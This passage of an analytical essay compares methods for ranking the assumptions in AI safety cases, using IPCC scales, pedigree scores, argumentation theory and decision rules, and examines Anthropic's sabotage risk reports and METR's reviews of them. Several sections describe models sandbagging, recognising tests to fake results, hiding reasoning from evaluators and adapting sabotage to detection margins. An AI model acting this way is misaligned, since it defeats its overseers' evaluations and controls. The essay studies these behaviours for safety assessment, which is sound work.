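The result is worth 2.3 bits at c = 90%, which is within the author's range, and 0.8 bits at c = 50%, which is within the critic's. So two people who accept the same test results could differ by 1.5 bits because they disagree about whether a planted fault is a fair stand-in for a natural one, which is a partly conceptual question.

A proof can also be scored in bits. Suppose theorists who try to prove a claim publish a convincing proof within a year 50% of the time if the claim is true, and 2% of the time, by mistake, if it is false. A published proof then has a likelihood ratio of 25, or 4.6 bits. But bits measure only how far evidence should move a reviewer, so her final probability also depends on where she started. This proof would raise a conjecture from 10% to 74%, while one bit of evidence would raise a capability assumption from 90% to 95%. Ranking the two by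 bits would put the conjecture first, even though the capability assumption is more probable.

### Confidence and likelihood at the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, has to report findings from physics, ecology and economics together. Its 2007 report used different scales for them. According to an IPCC meeting report (2010), the working group on physical science mostly stated likelihoods, while the group on the effects of climate change combined likelihood with confidence. The group on reducing emissions described only the evidence and how far experts agreed, instead of using either scale, partly because of the disciplines it covered.

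Authors could easily confuse the two scales because the IPCC then defined both in terms of probability. "High confidence" meant about an eight in ten chance of being correct, and "likely" meant a probability above 66%. The first two groups sometimes interpreted the scales differently.

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) separated likelihood from confidence in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Likelihood remained a probability, expressed in terms such as "very likely" (90–100%) and "likely" (66–100%). Confidence became a judgment about how valid a finding is, on five levels from very low to very high, and they told authors not to interpret it as a probability.

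Authors work out their confidence from two other ratings, evidence (limited, medium or robust) and agreement (low, medium or high). These give nine combinations, which form 36 pairs. In 27 pairs, one combination ranks above the other because it is at least as high on both ratings and higher on at least one. For example, robust evidence with high agreement ranks above medium evidence with medium agreement. The other nine pairs can't be ordered this way because each combination is higher on one rating and lower on the other, as with limited evidence with high agreement and robust evidence with low agreement.

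Authors can still choose among five levels of confidence, which form a total order. The note doesn't give a formula for choosing the level. Confidence should generally rise with evidence and agreement, but authors may assign different levels of confidence to findings with the same ratings on both.

Authors face a harder comparison earlier, when they rate the evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues count theory, data, models, expert judgment and understanding of mechanisms all as evidence. An author who compares a finding supported by good theory and few data with one supported by many data and little theory has to decide how much weight to give each kind of support, and separating confidence from likelihood doesn't make that decision easier.

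The note also identifies findings that shouldn't get a level of confidence. If a variable is ambiguous, or scientists can't measure it well or know little about the processes behind it, authors should report only the evidence and the agreement. This group would probably include "The model isn't scheming" but not "The model's pass rate will change by less than five points when tasks contain a sign of testing", which authors could give a likelihood if they had enough test results.

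"About as likely as not" means a probability of 33–66%, and the note tells authors not to use it to express a lack of knowledge. The note also suggests rating a conditional finding separately from its condition. A reviewer might have high confidence that, if a model isn't deliberately underperforming, it lacks a capability, but report only limited evidence and low agreement about whether it is underperforming.

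Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that a group tends to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down a rating before the discussion starts. This advice would also suit safety reviewers, especially when they rate conceptual assumptions, for which they may have little to rely on besides agreement.

Readers don't always interpret likelihood terms as authors intend. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues reported in 2009 that people shown sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report took its likelihood terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the official definitions. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite earlier evidence that readers may interpret a term differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. If so, a reader could take "unlikely" to mean a different probability for a catastrophe than for a minor fault, and a ranking meant to show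 plausibility would partly reflect harm.

The IPCC has kept both scales and sometimes applies them to the same finding. Its 2021 report says that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would very likely warm the planet by 2°C to 5°C in the long run. It gives high confidence to the lower end and medium confidence to the upper end. This is more informative than a single rating because it shows which end is less secure. But readers have to work out how much medium confidence should weaken a "very likely".

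Experts can often report higher confidence by giving a wider probability range. A team might have medium confidence that a probability is between 80% and 90%, and, from the same evidence, high confidence that it is between 60% and 95%. If one team reports the first range and another reports the second, a reader may think they disagree.

The philosophers Jebeile and Drouet (2014) describe combining assessments of different kinds of uncertainty as a difficult task, which the guidance regulates. The likelihood and confidence scales, like opinions in subjective logic, distinguish a lack of evidence from a probability of 50%. They don't determine whether "very likely" with medium confidence ranks above "likely" with high confidence, because the first is higher on likelihood and the second is higher on confidence.

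### Pedigree scores

Analysts have also applied multiple ratings directly to assumptions. In 1990, Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz introduced "pedigree" scores, which rate how people produced information, as part of a scheme for reporting the uncertainty of numbers. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, produced for the European Food Safety Authority, describes the scores as a way to cover aspects of uncertainty that quantitative methods can't easily analyse.

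The original scheme for research scores theory, data, acceptance by peers and consensus among colleagues separately, each from 0 to 4. For consensus, a result accepted by "all but cranks" gets 4 and one accepted by "all but rebels" gets 3. For theory, an established theory gets 4 and a definition gets 0. This makes sense for a scientific estimate, but it would be misleading for some conceptual assumptions. "Every attack is either conventional or novel" would get 0 for theory even though it is true by definition.

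In *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments*, Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen (2005) adapted the scheme to the assumptions behind environmental forecasts. They wanted to find what they called weak links, which were assumptions that left a lot of room for the analyst's preferences and strongly influenced the result.

They tested the method on a Dutch forecast of how climate change would affect the length of the growing season. Eight participants agreed on a list of 23 assumptions and chose seven as the most important. They then scored each of the seven from 0 to 2 on six criteria, where a higher score means less room for preference. The average scores for three of them were:

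| Criterion | Choice of climate model | Sensitivity of the climate | Relevance of growing season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little influence from limited time, money or data | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Plausibility | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Few alternative assumptions | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Agreement among peers | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Agreement among stakeholders | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Little influence from the analyst's views and interests | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
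| **Average** | **0.9** | **1.2** | **1.0** |

These assumptions are of different kinds. The climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases is an empirical matter, while the relevance of the growing season depends on the forecast's purpose. Kloprogge and colleagues gave all six criteria equal weight because they saw no hierarchy among them.

The average pedigree scores for the seven assumptions all lie between 0.9 and 1.2, so they hardly distinguish one assumption from another. The assumption about relevance is one of the two most plausible, but its average is among the lowest because the analysts could easily have chosen a different indicator. A low pedigree score therefore doesn't mean an assumption is probably false.

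The assumption about the climate's sensitivity beats the choice of climate model on all six criteria, but in the other 20 pairs neither assumption beats the other on every criterion. If the criteria were independent, one pair in 32 would be ordered this way, so one in 21 is about what one would expect. Kloprogge and colleagues instead plotted each assumption's average score against its influence on the result, and those two numbers order 16 of the 21 pairs. Most of that order comes from the averaging, and so from the decision to weight the criteria equally, and many of the differences are only 0.1 or 0.2 points.

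The plot was still useful for finding the weakest assumption. The choice of climate model had the lowest average, and no other assumption had more influence on the result. An analyst could therefore check it first without trusting the rest of the order.

A second group scored 14 assumptions about deaths and hospital admissions from ozone. Its members agreed more closely, possibly because they discussed half the assumptions criterion by criterion before scoring them. They disagreed more about the assumptions they had not discussed. The group was also smaller, since three people had dropped out at the last minute.

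PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, says the method's weaknesses include its sensitivity to who takes part and to the procedure the facilitator uses. It adds that the method offers no clear way to handle extensive disagreement about the scores. Reviewers of an AI safety case would have to expect such disagreement about a model's motives. The agency also credits the method with making people discuss technical assumptions as well as politically controversial ones.

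In a later version, *A method for the analysis of assumptions in model-based environmental assessments*, Kloprogge, Van der Sluijs and Petersen (2011) suggest that external reviewers could also apply the method. This would be an advantage for safety cases, because a developer grading its own assumptions has a reason to understate how far its interests shaped them.

### The risk that an assumption is wrong

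Some risk analysts ask more directly what would happen if an assumption were false. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) questioned whether probabilities can properly reflect what analysts know about rare catastrophes. A calculated probability depends on assumptions, including tacit ones, so *Assumptions in quantitative risk assessments* calls for analysts to consider how much they know and how reality might deviate from those assumptions.

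Terje Aven proposed in 2013 that analysts assess the "assumption deviation risk" of each assumption. They estimate how far reality might deviate from the assumption, how likely that is and what effect it would have, then rate the strength of the knowledge behind these estimates. In 2016 Christine Berner and Roger Flage sorted uncertain assumptions into six classes, based on how strongly analysts believe an assumption will deviate from reality, how much a deviation would affect the calculated risk and how strong the knowledge is. They also gave advice on how to treat the assumptions in each class.

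In *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment*, Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues applied a version of this to flooding at a French nuclear power plant. They calculated how far each assumption could deviate before the risk crossed an illustrative limit, then compared this margin with the deviation that experts expected.

One assumption was that engineers could estimate the probability of extreme floods by extrapolating from smaller ones. The experts saw a 50% chance that this was wrong and expected a deviation of 50%. The margin was only 24%, so the assumption counted as very critical. Another assumption was that debris would make a cooling system fail. The experts saw a 5% chance of a 5% deviation, and the margin was 26%, so this assumption was not critical.

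The experts had strong knowledge about both assumptions, and they knew enough about floods to have good reason to doubt the extrapolation. These are consistent because the rating applies to their estimates of the deviation, not to the assumption itself.

Strength of knowledge is a weighted average of five criteria, each scored from 1 to 3. Experts set the weights by comparing the criteria in pairs. They gave 0.42 to understanding of the phenomenon, 0.16 each to agreement among peers and the experts' own competence, and 0.13 each to reliable data and the realism of the assumptions. An extra point for understanding therefore raises the average more than three times as much as an extra point for data.

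These weights determine how much each kind of support counts relative to the others. Suppose a capability assumption gets 3 for data and 1 for understanding, because testers have measured the capability many times but nobody knows why the model has it. A conceptual assumption gets 1 for data and 3 for understanding. Both get 2 for realism, 2 for agreement and 3 for competence. The capability assumption scores 1.87, which counts as moderate knowledge, and the conceptual one scores 2.45, which counts as strong. Swapping the weights for data and understanding would swap the two scores. Weights that experts chose for floods may not suit AI, where people can often measure behaviour that they can't explain.

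### Three assumptions about a saboteur

The debate argument discussed earlier is a good test of the method because its last step is a calculation. An AI agent takes 10,000 actions and makes at most ten errors, while sabotage would take fifty bad actions, so the agent makes too few errors to commit sabotage. That conclusion depends on an assumption about capability, one about motives and one about concepts. The chances and sizes of the deviations in the table are invented.

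| | Capability: sabotage takes at least fifty bad actions | Motive: the model didn't hold back in training | Concept: counting wrong answers captures the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of deviation | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Likely deviation | Thirty bad actions are enough | 200 bad actions instead of ten | The agent does harm without giving any wrong answer |
| Margin | Safe if sabotage takes more than ten | Safe if there are fewer than fifty | None that anyone can calculate |
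| Strength of knowledge | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |
| Criticality | Not very critical | Very critical | No grade |

The method helps with the first two. A reviewer looking only at the chance of deviation would worry more about the capability assumption, at 25%, than the motives assumption, at 20%. But the effect of a deviation and the strength of knowledge both suggest she should worry more about motives. Whatever her exact probabilities, she can see that a model that held back would break the argument, while a moderate error about sabotage would not.

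The size of a deviation is harder to interpret for an assumption about a model's motives than for one about a flood, because the model may adapt to the margin. If it can work out that sabotage takes fifty bad actions, it may hide at least that many, so widening the margin might only make the deviation larger. The reviewer should assume that a deviation in motives will be large enough to matter if the model is capable of it, and judge only how likely the deviation is.

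Bani-Mustafa and colleagues calculate each margin with the other assumptions held fixed, which can hide a combined failure. Suppose an analyst assumes that the agent makes 10 bad actions and that sabotage takes 50, but the agent actually makes 35 and sabotage takes only 30. Either error alone is within its margin, but together they let the sabotage succeed. As a partial safeguard, the method includes further analysis of assumptions that are "not very critical" when there are several of them.

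Bani-Mustafa and colleagues' method can't grade the conceptual assumption at all, because it excludes assumptions about the structure of a model and any that analysts can't measure numerically. If the agent can do harm by choosing which true results to report, the number of wrong answers stays at ten and the calculation still shows a safe system. The reviewer could try to include this danger by counting each misleading selection as, say, half a bad action. But to choose that fraction, she would need to know how selective reporting compares with lying as a way to do harm, which the conceptual assumption left open.

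## Can whole arguments be ranked when their assumptions are only partly ordered?

Regulators approve or reject a system based on an argument that depends on several assumptions at once, so someone has to combine judgments about the individual assumptions into a judgment about the whole argument.

In an online discussion of formal proofs in AI safety, a commenter suggested making a table with a row for each approach to alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend) and a column for each assumption. Researchers would then rank the approaches by how well grounded their assumptions are overall. One example was the assumption that a model trained only to predict data doesn't behave strategically. The commenter thought that nobody could justify this assumption in the real world, but that theorists could start from it and later replace it with something better grounded.

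Here is a small table of this type for two arguments that an AI agent won't seriously damage a company's research:

| | No holding back | Right skills | Fair trial | Quick response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests** | Needed | Needed | | |
| **Monitoring** | | | Needed | Needed |

The argument from tests starts with the agent failing tests of sabotage skills. The developer concludes that the agent lacks those skills, assuming that it isn't holding back. The developer then concludes that the agent can't do serious damage, assuming that the tests covered the right skills. The argument from monitoring starts with a trial in which a monitor caught nearly all the sabotage that staff had planted. The developer concludes that the monitor would catch real sabotage, assuming that the trial was fair, and then that staff would stop it in time, assuming that they respond quickly.

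If one argument needed only some of the other's assumptions, the table alone would show that its assumptions were at least as likely to all be true. These two arguments share no assumptions, so researchers need a rule for combining the assumptions within each argument. They also need to fill in the table correctly. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that much early research is working out what an approach implicitly assumes, so an empty cell may mean only that nobody has noticed the assumption.

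### Weakest link and last link

*A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2018) sets out several rules for ranking arguments in ASPIC+, a mathematical framework for reasoning with arguments that may conflict. An ASPIC+ argument starts from premises and reaches its conclusion in steps. A strict step guarantees its result if what came before is true, while a defeasible step only supports its result, as when someone infers that an animal flies because it is a bird. The user supplies one order for the defeasible steps and another for the uncertain premises, and either order may be partial.

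The last-link rule compares only the last defeasible steps of two arguments, or their uncertain premises if neither has a defeasible step. The weakest-link rule compares all the defeasible steps and all the uncertain premises. If the arguments have both kinds of element, one ranks below the other only if it does worse on both.

Comparing two sets of steps takes a further rule, and there are two versions:

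- **Elitist:** one set ranks below another if it has a member that is weaker than *every* member of the other.
- **Democratic:** one set ranks below another if each of its members is weaker than *some* member of the other.

Suppose nobody disputes the test and trial results, so only the steps matter. A reviewer ranks the assumptions behind the steps from most to least secure: right skills, quick response, fair trial, no holding back.

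| Rule | What decides the comparison | Lower-ranked argument |
|---|---|---|
| Last link, either version | Quick response is weaker than right skills | Monitoring |
| Weakest link, elitist | No holding back is weaker than both monitoring assumptions | Tests |
| Weakest link, democratic | Both monitoring assumptions are weaker than right skills | Monitoring |

The reviewer has ranked all four assumptions, but the rules still give different results for the arguments. Despite its name, the democratic version of the weakest-link rule compares the strongest links in this case.

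Theorists have suggested that the two rules suit different subjects. Suppose a library may exclude people who misbehave but may not exclude professors, and a professor snores. Snoring may not be misbehaviour, but the conflict is between the two legal rules, so a lawyer might reasonably compare only those, as the last-link rule does. But if someone predicts that a woman likes whisky because she was born in Scotland and is therefore probably Scottish, doubt about either step should weaken the prediction. Safety arguments are mostly predictions, so the weakest-link rule fits them better.

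The last-link rule's ranking also depends on how a developer writes the argument. Suppose both developers turn their assumptions into premises and deduce their conclusions using only strict rules. Neither argument then has a defeasible step, so the last-link rule compares the premises. Under the elitist version, the argument from tests now ranks lower, although it ranked higher before the rewriting and its assumptions have not changed.

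The democratic version has a different flaw, because it lets a developer improve an argument's position by adding an assumption. In an example from Modgil and Prakken, an argument with one premise ranks below a rival with a stronger premise, but no longer does once it gains a second premise that isn't weaker than the rival's. A developer could exploit this by adding a secure but irrelevant assumption, such as that the office has electricity. Modgil and Prakken prove that adding assumptions can't improve an argument's position in this way under the elitist version.

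The elitist weakest-link rule is therefore the best of these for safety arguments, but it can still favour the argument that is more likely to fail. The table below gives two sets of invented probabilities that both fit the reviewer's order. Each probability is the chance that a step holds if all earlier steps hold.

| | Right skills | Quick response | Fair trial | No holding back | Tests argument holds | Monitoring argument holds |
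|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 99% | 90% | 85% | 70% | 69% | 77% |
| Second set | 99% | 84% | 83% | 80% | 79% | 70% |

The rule ranks the argument from tests lower in both cases, but in the second case that argument is more likely to hold. An argument with one rather weak assumption can be more likely to hold than an argument with two that are only slightly better, and we can't tell when this happens from a ranking that doesn't measure how much better one assumption is than another.

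### When a comparison is missing

Now suppose that the reviewer can't say whether "no holding back" or "fair trial" is more secure, but otherwise keeps her order. That one missing comparison leaves the two arguments unranked under the elitist weakest-link rule, because the argument from tests has no assumption weaker than both monitoring assumptions, and the argument from monitoring has none weaker than both test assumptions.

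The last-link rule and the democratic rule still rank monitoring lower, but only because neither uses the assumption about holding back, which is the one the reviewer is unsure about.

A more cautious rule is to compare assumptions in pairs. Suppose the reviewer can match each assumption of one argument with a different assumption of the other that is no more secure. If the assumptions are independent, the first argument is then at least as likely to hold, whatever the exact probabilities. The second argument may have assumptions left over, since these can only make it less likely to hold. However, this rule often gives no answer. In the example, there is no such matching in either direction, even with the reviewer's original order of all four assumptions.

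ASPIC+ was designed for conflicts between arguments. When two arguments reach incompatible conclusions, an attack by one on the other succeeds unless the attacker ranks lower. If the arguments are tied or can't be ranked against each other, both attacks succeed. Suppose a critic argues from past misbehaviour that the agent *will* do serious damage, and the reviewer can't rank this against the argument from tests. Each argument defeats the other, and the most cautious standard in the framework accepts neither conclusion. The missing comparison therefore counts against the developer, who has the burden of proof.

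Other attacks succeed without any ranking. Modgil and Prakken describe an object that looks red while a red light is shining on it. Someone who mentions the light is arguing that the object's appearance is no reason to think it red, without claiming that it is some other colour. They call this an undercutting attack and let it succeed regardless of how strong the two arguments are. A critic who shows that an agent recognised its tests is making the same kind of attack. She doesn't have to show that the agent has dangerous skills, so nobody has to compare evidence about its motives with evidence about its abilities.

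If an argument relies on a premise only because nobody has shown the contrary, an argument for the contrary doesn't need to outrank it to defeat it. In a safety case, "the model isn't holding back" is often such a premise.

Anyone can suggest that a model is pretending, but the developer can attack the critic's premises in turn, for example by disputing whether the agent recognised the tests. Whether that reply succeeds may depend on the relative strength of the two arguments, so the framework postpones some comparisons between kinds of evidence but doesn't remove them.

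### Decisions without a ranking

A regulator may be able to decide without settling which argument is stronger. Suppose that deploying a system gains 10 units of value if all its assumptions hold and loses 50 if any fails, while not deploying it gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability that all the assumptions hold, the expected value of deployment is

10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50.

This is positive when p is above 5/6, or about 83%. A reviewer with a range of credences only needs to know whether the range lies above, below or across that figure.

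If the range includes 83%, she needs a decision rule for imprecise probabilities. Troffaes (2018) compares several in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*. One is *maximality*, which is explained in an online post, *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* Under this rule, a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability assignment she considers reasonable, and she may choose any option unless she prefers another to it. A stricter rule, Γ-maximin, chooses the option whose lowest expected value across those assignments is highest.

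| Range for p | Expected value of deployment | Maximality | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–95% | 1 to 7 | Deploy | Deploy |
| 70–95% | −8 to 7 | Either is permitted | Don't deploy |
| 50–80% | −20 to −2 | Don't deploy | Don't deploy |

In the first and last rows, the reviewer can decide without an exact probability. In the middle row, only the worst-case rule gives a definite answer, and it does so by adding a very cautious attitude to uncertainty, not new information about the assumptions. A regulator can have good reasons for such caution, but the result doesn't measure how plausible the assumptions are.

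Some critics of these rules would keep a single probability and record how easily new evidence would change it. That avoids the middle row, but the record doesn't affect today's decision unless the regulator adopts another rule for using it.

The choice of rule matters more when there are three options. Suppose a regulator can't rank two arguments but knows that exactly one has a serious flaw. Her probability that the flaw is in the first argument ranges from 30% to 70%. A close audit of the flawed argument would prevent 10 units of harm, and a close audit of the sound one would prevent none. Light audits of both would prevent 4 units whichever argument is flawed.

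Each close audit has an expected value between 3 and 7. The worst-case rule therefore selects the light audits, which guarantee a value of 4. Maximality permits all three options because none beats another under every probability in the range.

In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast these two rules with *E-admissibility*, which permits an option only if it is best under at least one probability in the range. This excludes the light audits because, whatever the true probability, one of the close audits has an expected value of at least 5. Maximality permits them because it compares options only in pairs.

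The regulator could also toss a fair coin to decide which argument to audit closely. If the probability that the flaw is in the first argument is q, the coin's expected value is

½ × 10q + ½ × 10(1 − q) = 5.

This is better than the light audits under every probability, so all three rules exclude the light audits once the coin is an option. Under the worst-case rule, the regulator chooses the coin. She can therefore defend her decision without knowing which argument is weaker, and a developer can't predict which one she will examine.

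### Asking for two arguments

Another way to avoid the choice is to require both arguments for the same system. Suppose the reviewer puts the probability that the argument from tests holds between 60% and 95%, and the probability that the argument from monitoring holds between 75% and 85%. She can't rank them. If either would be enough to make the system safe, the chance that at least one holds can't be lower than 75%, because that is the least she would give monitoring alone. If their failures are independent, the figure is at least

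1 − (0.40 × 0.25) = 90%.

Cryptographers use the same idea when they encrypt data by two methods at once. It works best when the arguments rely on different kinds of assumption. A mathematical guarantee and a test of staff response times, for example, are less likely to fail together than two sets of capability tests.

A hidden shared assumption can remove most of the benefit of having two arguments. For example, the developer might have tried the monitor on sabotage techniques that the agent itself invented. That trial would be fair only if the agent offered its best techniques, so both arguments would depend on the assumption that the agent wasn't holding back. The chance that at least one argument holds could then be no higher than the chance that this assumption is true, and adding more arguments that rely on it wouldn't raise that limit.

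The requirement also doesn't help if each argument covers a different danger, because the regulator then needs both arguments to hold. It may not help her choose between two systems either. She can ask each developer for a second argument, but one of them may not have one.

### Ranking assumptions by the value of checking them

An alternative is to rank assumptions by how much the developer would gain from learning whether they are true. Suppose the argument needs two independent assumptions, one about shutdown with a credence of 0.95 and one about the model's motives with a credence of 0.8. The payoffs are the same as before, 10 if both hold and −50 otherwise.

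They both hold with a probability of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, so deployment has an expected value of

(0.76 × 10) − (0.24 × 50) = −4.4.

The developer should not deploy the system, and gets 0.

If the developer learns that the shutdown assumption is true, the chance that both hold rises to 0.8. The expected value of deployment is then 8 − 10 = −2, so the decision stays the same. It also stays the same if the assumption is false, so learning the truth about shutdown is worth nothing.

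If the developer instead learns that the motives assumption is true, the chance that both hold rises to 0.95, and deployment is worth 9.5 − 2.5 = 7. There is an 80% chance of learning this, so the information is worth

0.8 × 7 = 5.6.

This puts a claim about a procedure and a claim about motives on a single scale, in the same units as the benefits and losses of deployment. Unlike the priority score that Barrett and colleagues tried, the scale has no arbitrary weights. It also shows which doubts would change the decision.

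But an assumption's value on this scale also depends on which other assumptions have been confirmed. Once the developer has confirmed the motives assumption, the value of learning whether shutdown works rises from zero to 2.5, even though the shutdown assumption is exactly as plausible as before. Deployment is worth 7 without that information and 9.5 with it, because the developer can cancel if shutdown turns out not to work.

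The calculation also requires credences, though rough ones may be enough to rank the assumptions. If the credence in the motives assumption is anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, learning whether it is true is worth between 4.9 and 6.1, compared with between 0 and 2.5 for the shutdown assumption. This order holds only because the whole range is below 0.95. When an argument needs two independent assumptions and the developer can learn the truth of either, learning about the less probable one is always worth at least as much. A reviewer therefore needs to know which assumption is less probable to know which is more valuable to check.

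Actual checks also make mistakes. Suppose a check on motives always clears a model that isn't holding back, but also clears one that is with probability s. If the developer deploys only after a clear result, the check is worth

5.6 − 10s.

The check has no value once s, the rate at which a model can fool it, reaches 56%. The hypothetical model described earlier hid its abilities and failed a capability test 95% of the time, and a check it could fool that often would have no value here. The assumption that is most valuable to know about may therefore not be the one to spend money on checking. Choosing a value for s requires another judgment about what an adversary can do.

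Some conceptual assumptions are even harder to rank. One example is the assumption that counting wrong answers captures all the harm an agent can do. If reviewers can't agree what evidence would show this is true, "learning the truth" about it has no clear meaning, and the value of learning it depends on which substitute they choose.

### How Anthropic reached one verdict

Developers already combine such assumptions into verdicts, mostly without formulas. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of Claude Opus 4 acting on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. The report was a practice exercise, since, according to Anthropic (2025), the model hadn't reached the capability threshold at which the company's safety policy would require one.

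Three general claims supported the verdict:

1. The model is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that remain stable from one interaction to the next.

Bowman and colleagues found these claims reassuring but not sufficient, so they examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models or sabotaging decisions in a major government. For each route, they listed the factors that reduced the risk and estimated how strong each factor was. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) described six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people. The traditional division into arguments about capability, alignment and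 control proved inadequate for current models.

Concluding that the overall risk is low because each of the nine risks is low requires two more assumptions. The first is that the list leaves out no important risk, which is a conceptual claim of the same type as the completeness claims in the cyber argument. The second is that the risks are small enough for their total to be low, since nine risks of 0.1% each could add up to 0.9%.

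METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used some non-public evidence in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The reviewers rated the reasoning and information behind each claim separately from whether they agreed with it. "Non-critical" means that they had at least one significant objection but didn't think it affected the main conclusion.

| Claim | Reasoning | Information | Agreement |
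|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Overall risk is very low | Non-critical | Non-critical | Agree |

METR agreed more fully with the overall verdict than with two of the three claims behind it. This makes sense if the claims partly back each other up, so that even a model with bad goals would be too unreliable to carry out a complicated plan. Under a weakest-link rule, METR's position would be inconsistent, because the whole argument could be rated no higher than its weakest claim.

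The claims also depend on each other, and METR's main objection was about this. Anthropic's evidence about the model's goals came largely from an alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits looking for bad behaviour. A model that recognises the tests can fake a good result, but Anthropic argued that this one would reveal any sustained deception in its written reasoning, because it wasn't capable of hiding its reasoning on complex tasks. So the claim about goals depended on the quality of the assessment, which depended on a claim about capability.

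METR doubted that this claim about capability covered the relevant case, because recognising a test, or leaving bad goals out of written reasoning, might be a simple habit that the model had picked up in training. In ASPIC+ terms this is an undercutting attack, because METR was arguing that the clean assessment was weaker evidence of good goals than Anthropic believed, not that the model had bad goals. The reviewers thought bad goals unlikely, given experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of this one.

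The objection became more serious because of how the model may have been trained. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad reasoning may learn to leave that reasoning out of what it writes while still using it.

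METR also disputed some evidence about capability. It thought the model might manage hour-long software tasks with a very expensive set-up, such as taking a vote among a thousand attempts. Anthropic had cited the model's weakness against manipulative prompts as a sign of its unreliability, but METR thought this was almost no evidence of how it would perform on complex tasks. METR was also not persuaded that a scheming model would have no reason to look weak, since it might be waiting for a better opportunity.

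None of these objections changed the verdict. METR graded each one minor, significant or critical depending on how likely it was to affect a claim or the main conclusion. The published review has nine minor, three significant and no critical objections. The same scale works for objections about capability, motives and evaluation quality. It resembles the value-of-information ranking because both depend on whether a doubt would change the answer. It also has the same limitation, since a reviewer has to understand the whole argument before grading any part of it.

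METR found that difficult because the report did not make clear how much each piece of evidence mattered. For example, Anthropic gave three reasons to think that the model couldn't hide its reasoning, without saying which mattered most. METR asked Anthropic to identify which evidence would change the conclusion if it were wrong.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, arranged the argument differently. It began with prior expectations, based on earlier models and on what training rewards, then covered the alignment assessment and finally the model's inability to undermine that assessment. It used the model's limited reliability on complex tasks as part of the case for trusting the assessment, whereas the 2025 report had made limited reliability a general claim of its own. The new arrangement makes the dependence between the claims easier to see. It also shows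 how much of the evidence about motives would weaken if a future model became reliable enough to deceive its evaluators.

Evaluator competence was in dispute again in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers another part of Anthropic's risk reporting. METR questioned using survey answers as evidence because its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated responses to similar surveys. It also thought the argument overlooked the danger that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. The survey problem makes an assumption less certain, while the overlooked danger means the conclusion could be wrong even if every listed assumption were true.

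In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the trust that can request an external review had not requested one. The boundary between the two grades is not obvious to outsiders. METR's 2025 review called the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in its main text.

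The August report came closer to a formula. It divided naturally arising misalignment into three types: known; hidden and pervasive; and hidden but limited to particular situations. For each type, it treated expected harm as a product of factors, including how likely the misalignment is and how likely it is to escape correction. But most of the factors had only ordinal grades.

The next table replaces the grades with two sets of invented numbers. "High" is 90% and "low" is 5% in both. "Very low" is 0.5% in the first set and 2% in the second, and "somewhat low" is 20% in the first and 30% in the second. The worst catastrophe and the harm from pervasive misalignment, which had no grade, are both set at 1.

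| Type of misalignment | Grades | Result, first set | Result, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High × low × low | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| Hidden and pervasive | Very low × ungraded × somewhat low | 0.10% | 0.60% |
| Hidden, in particular situations | Low × low | 0.25% | 0.25% |

Both sets of numbers are consistent with the order of the grades. Hidden, pervasive misalignment contributes least to the total under the first set and most under the second, so someone who has only the grades can't tell which type deserves the most attention.
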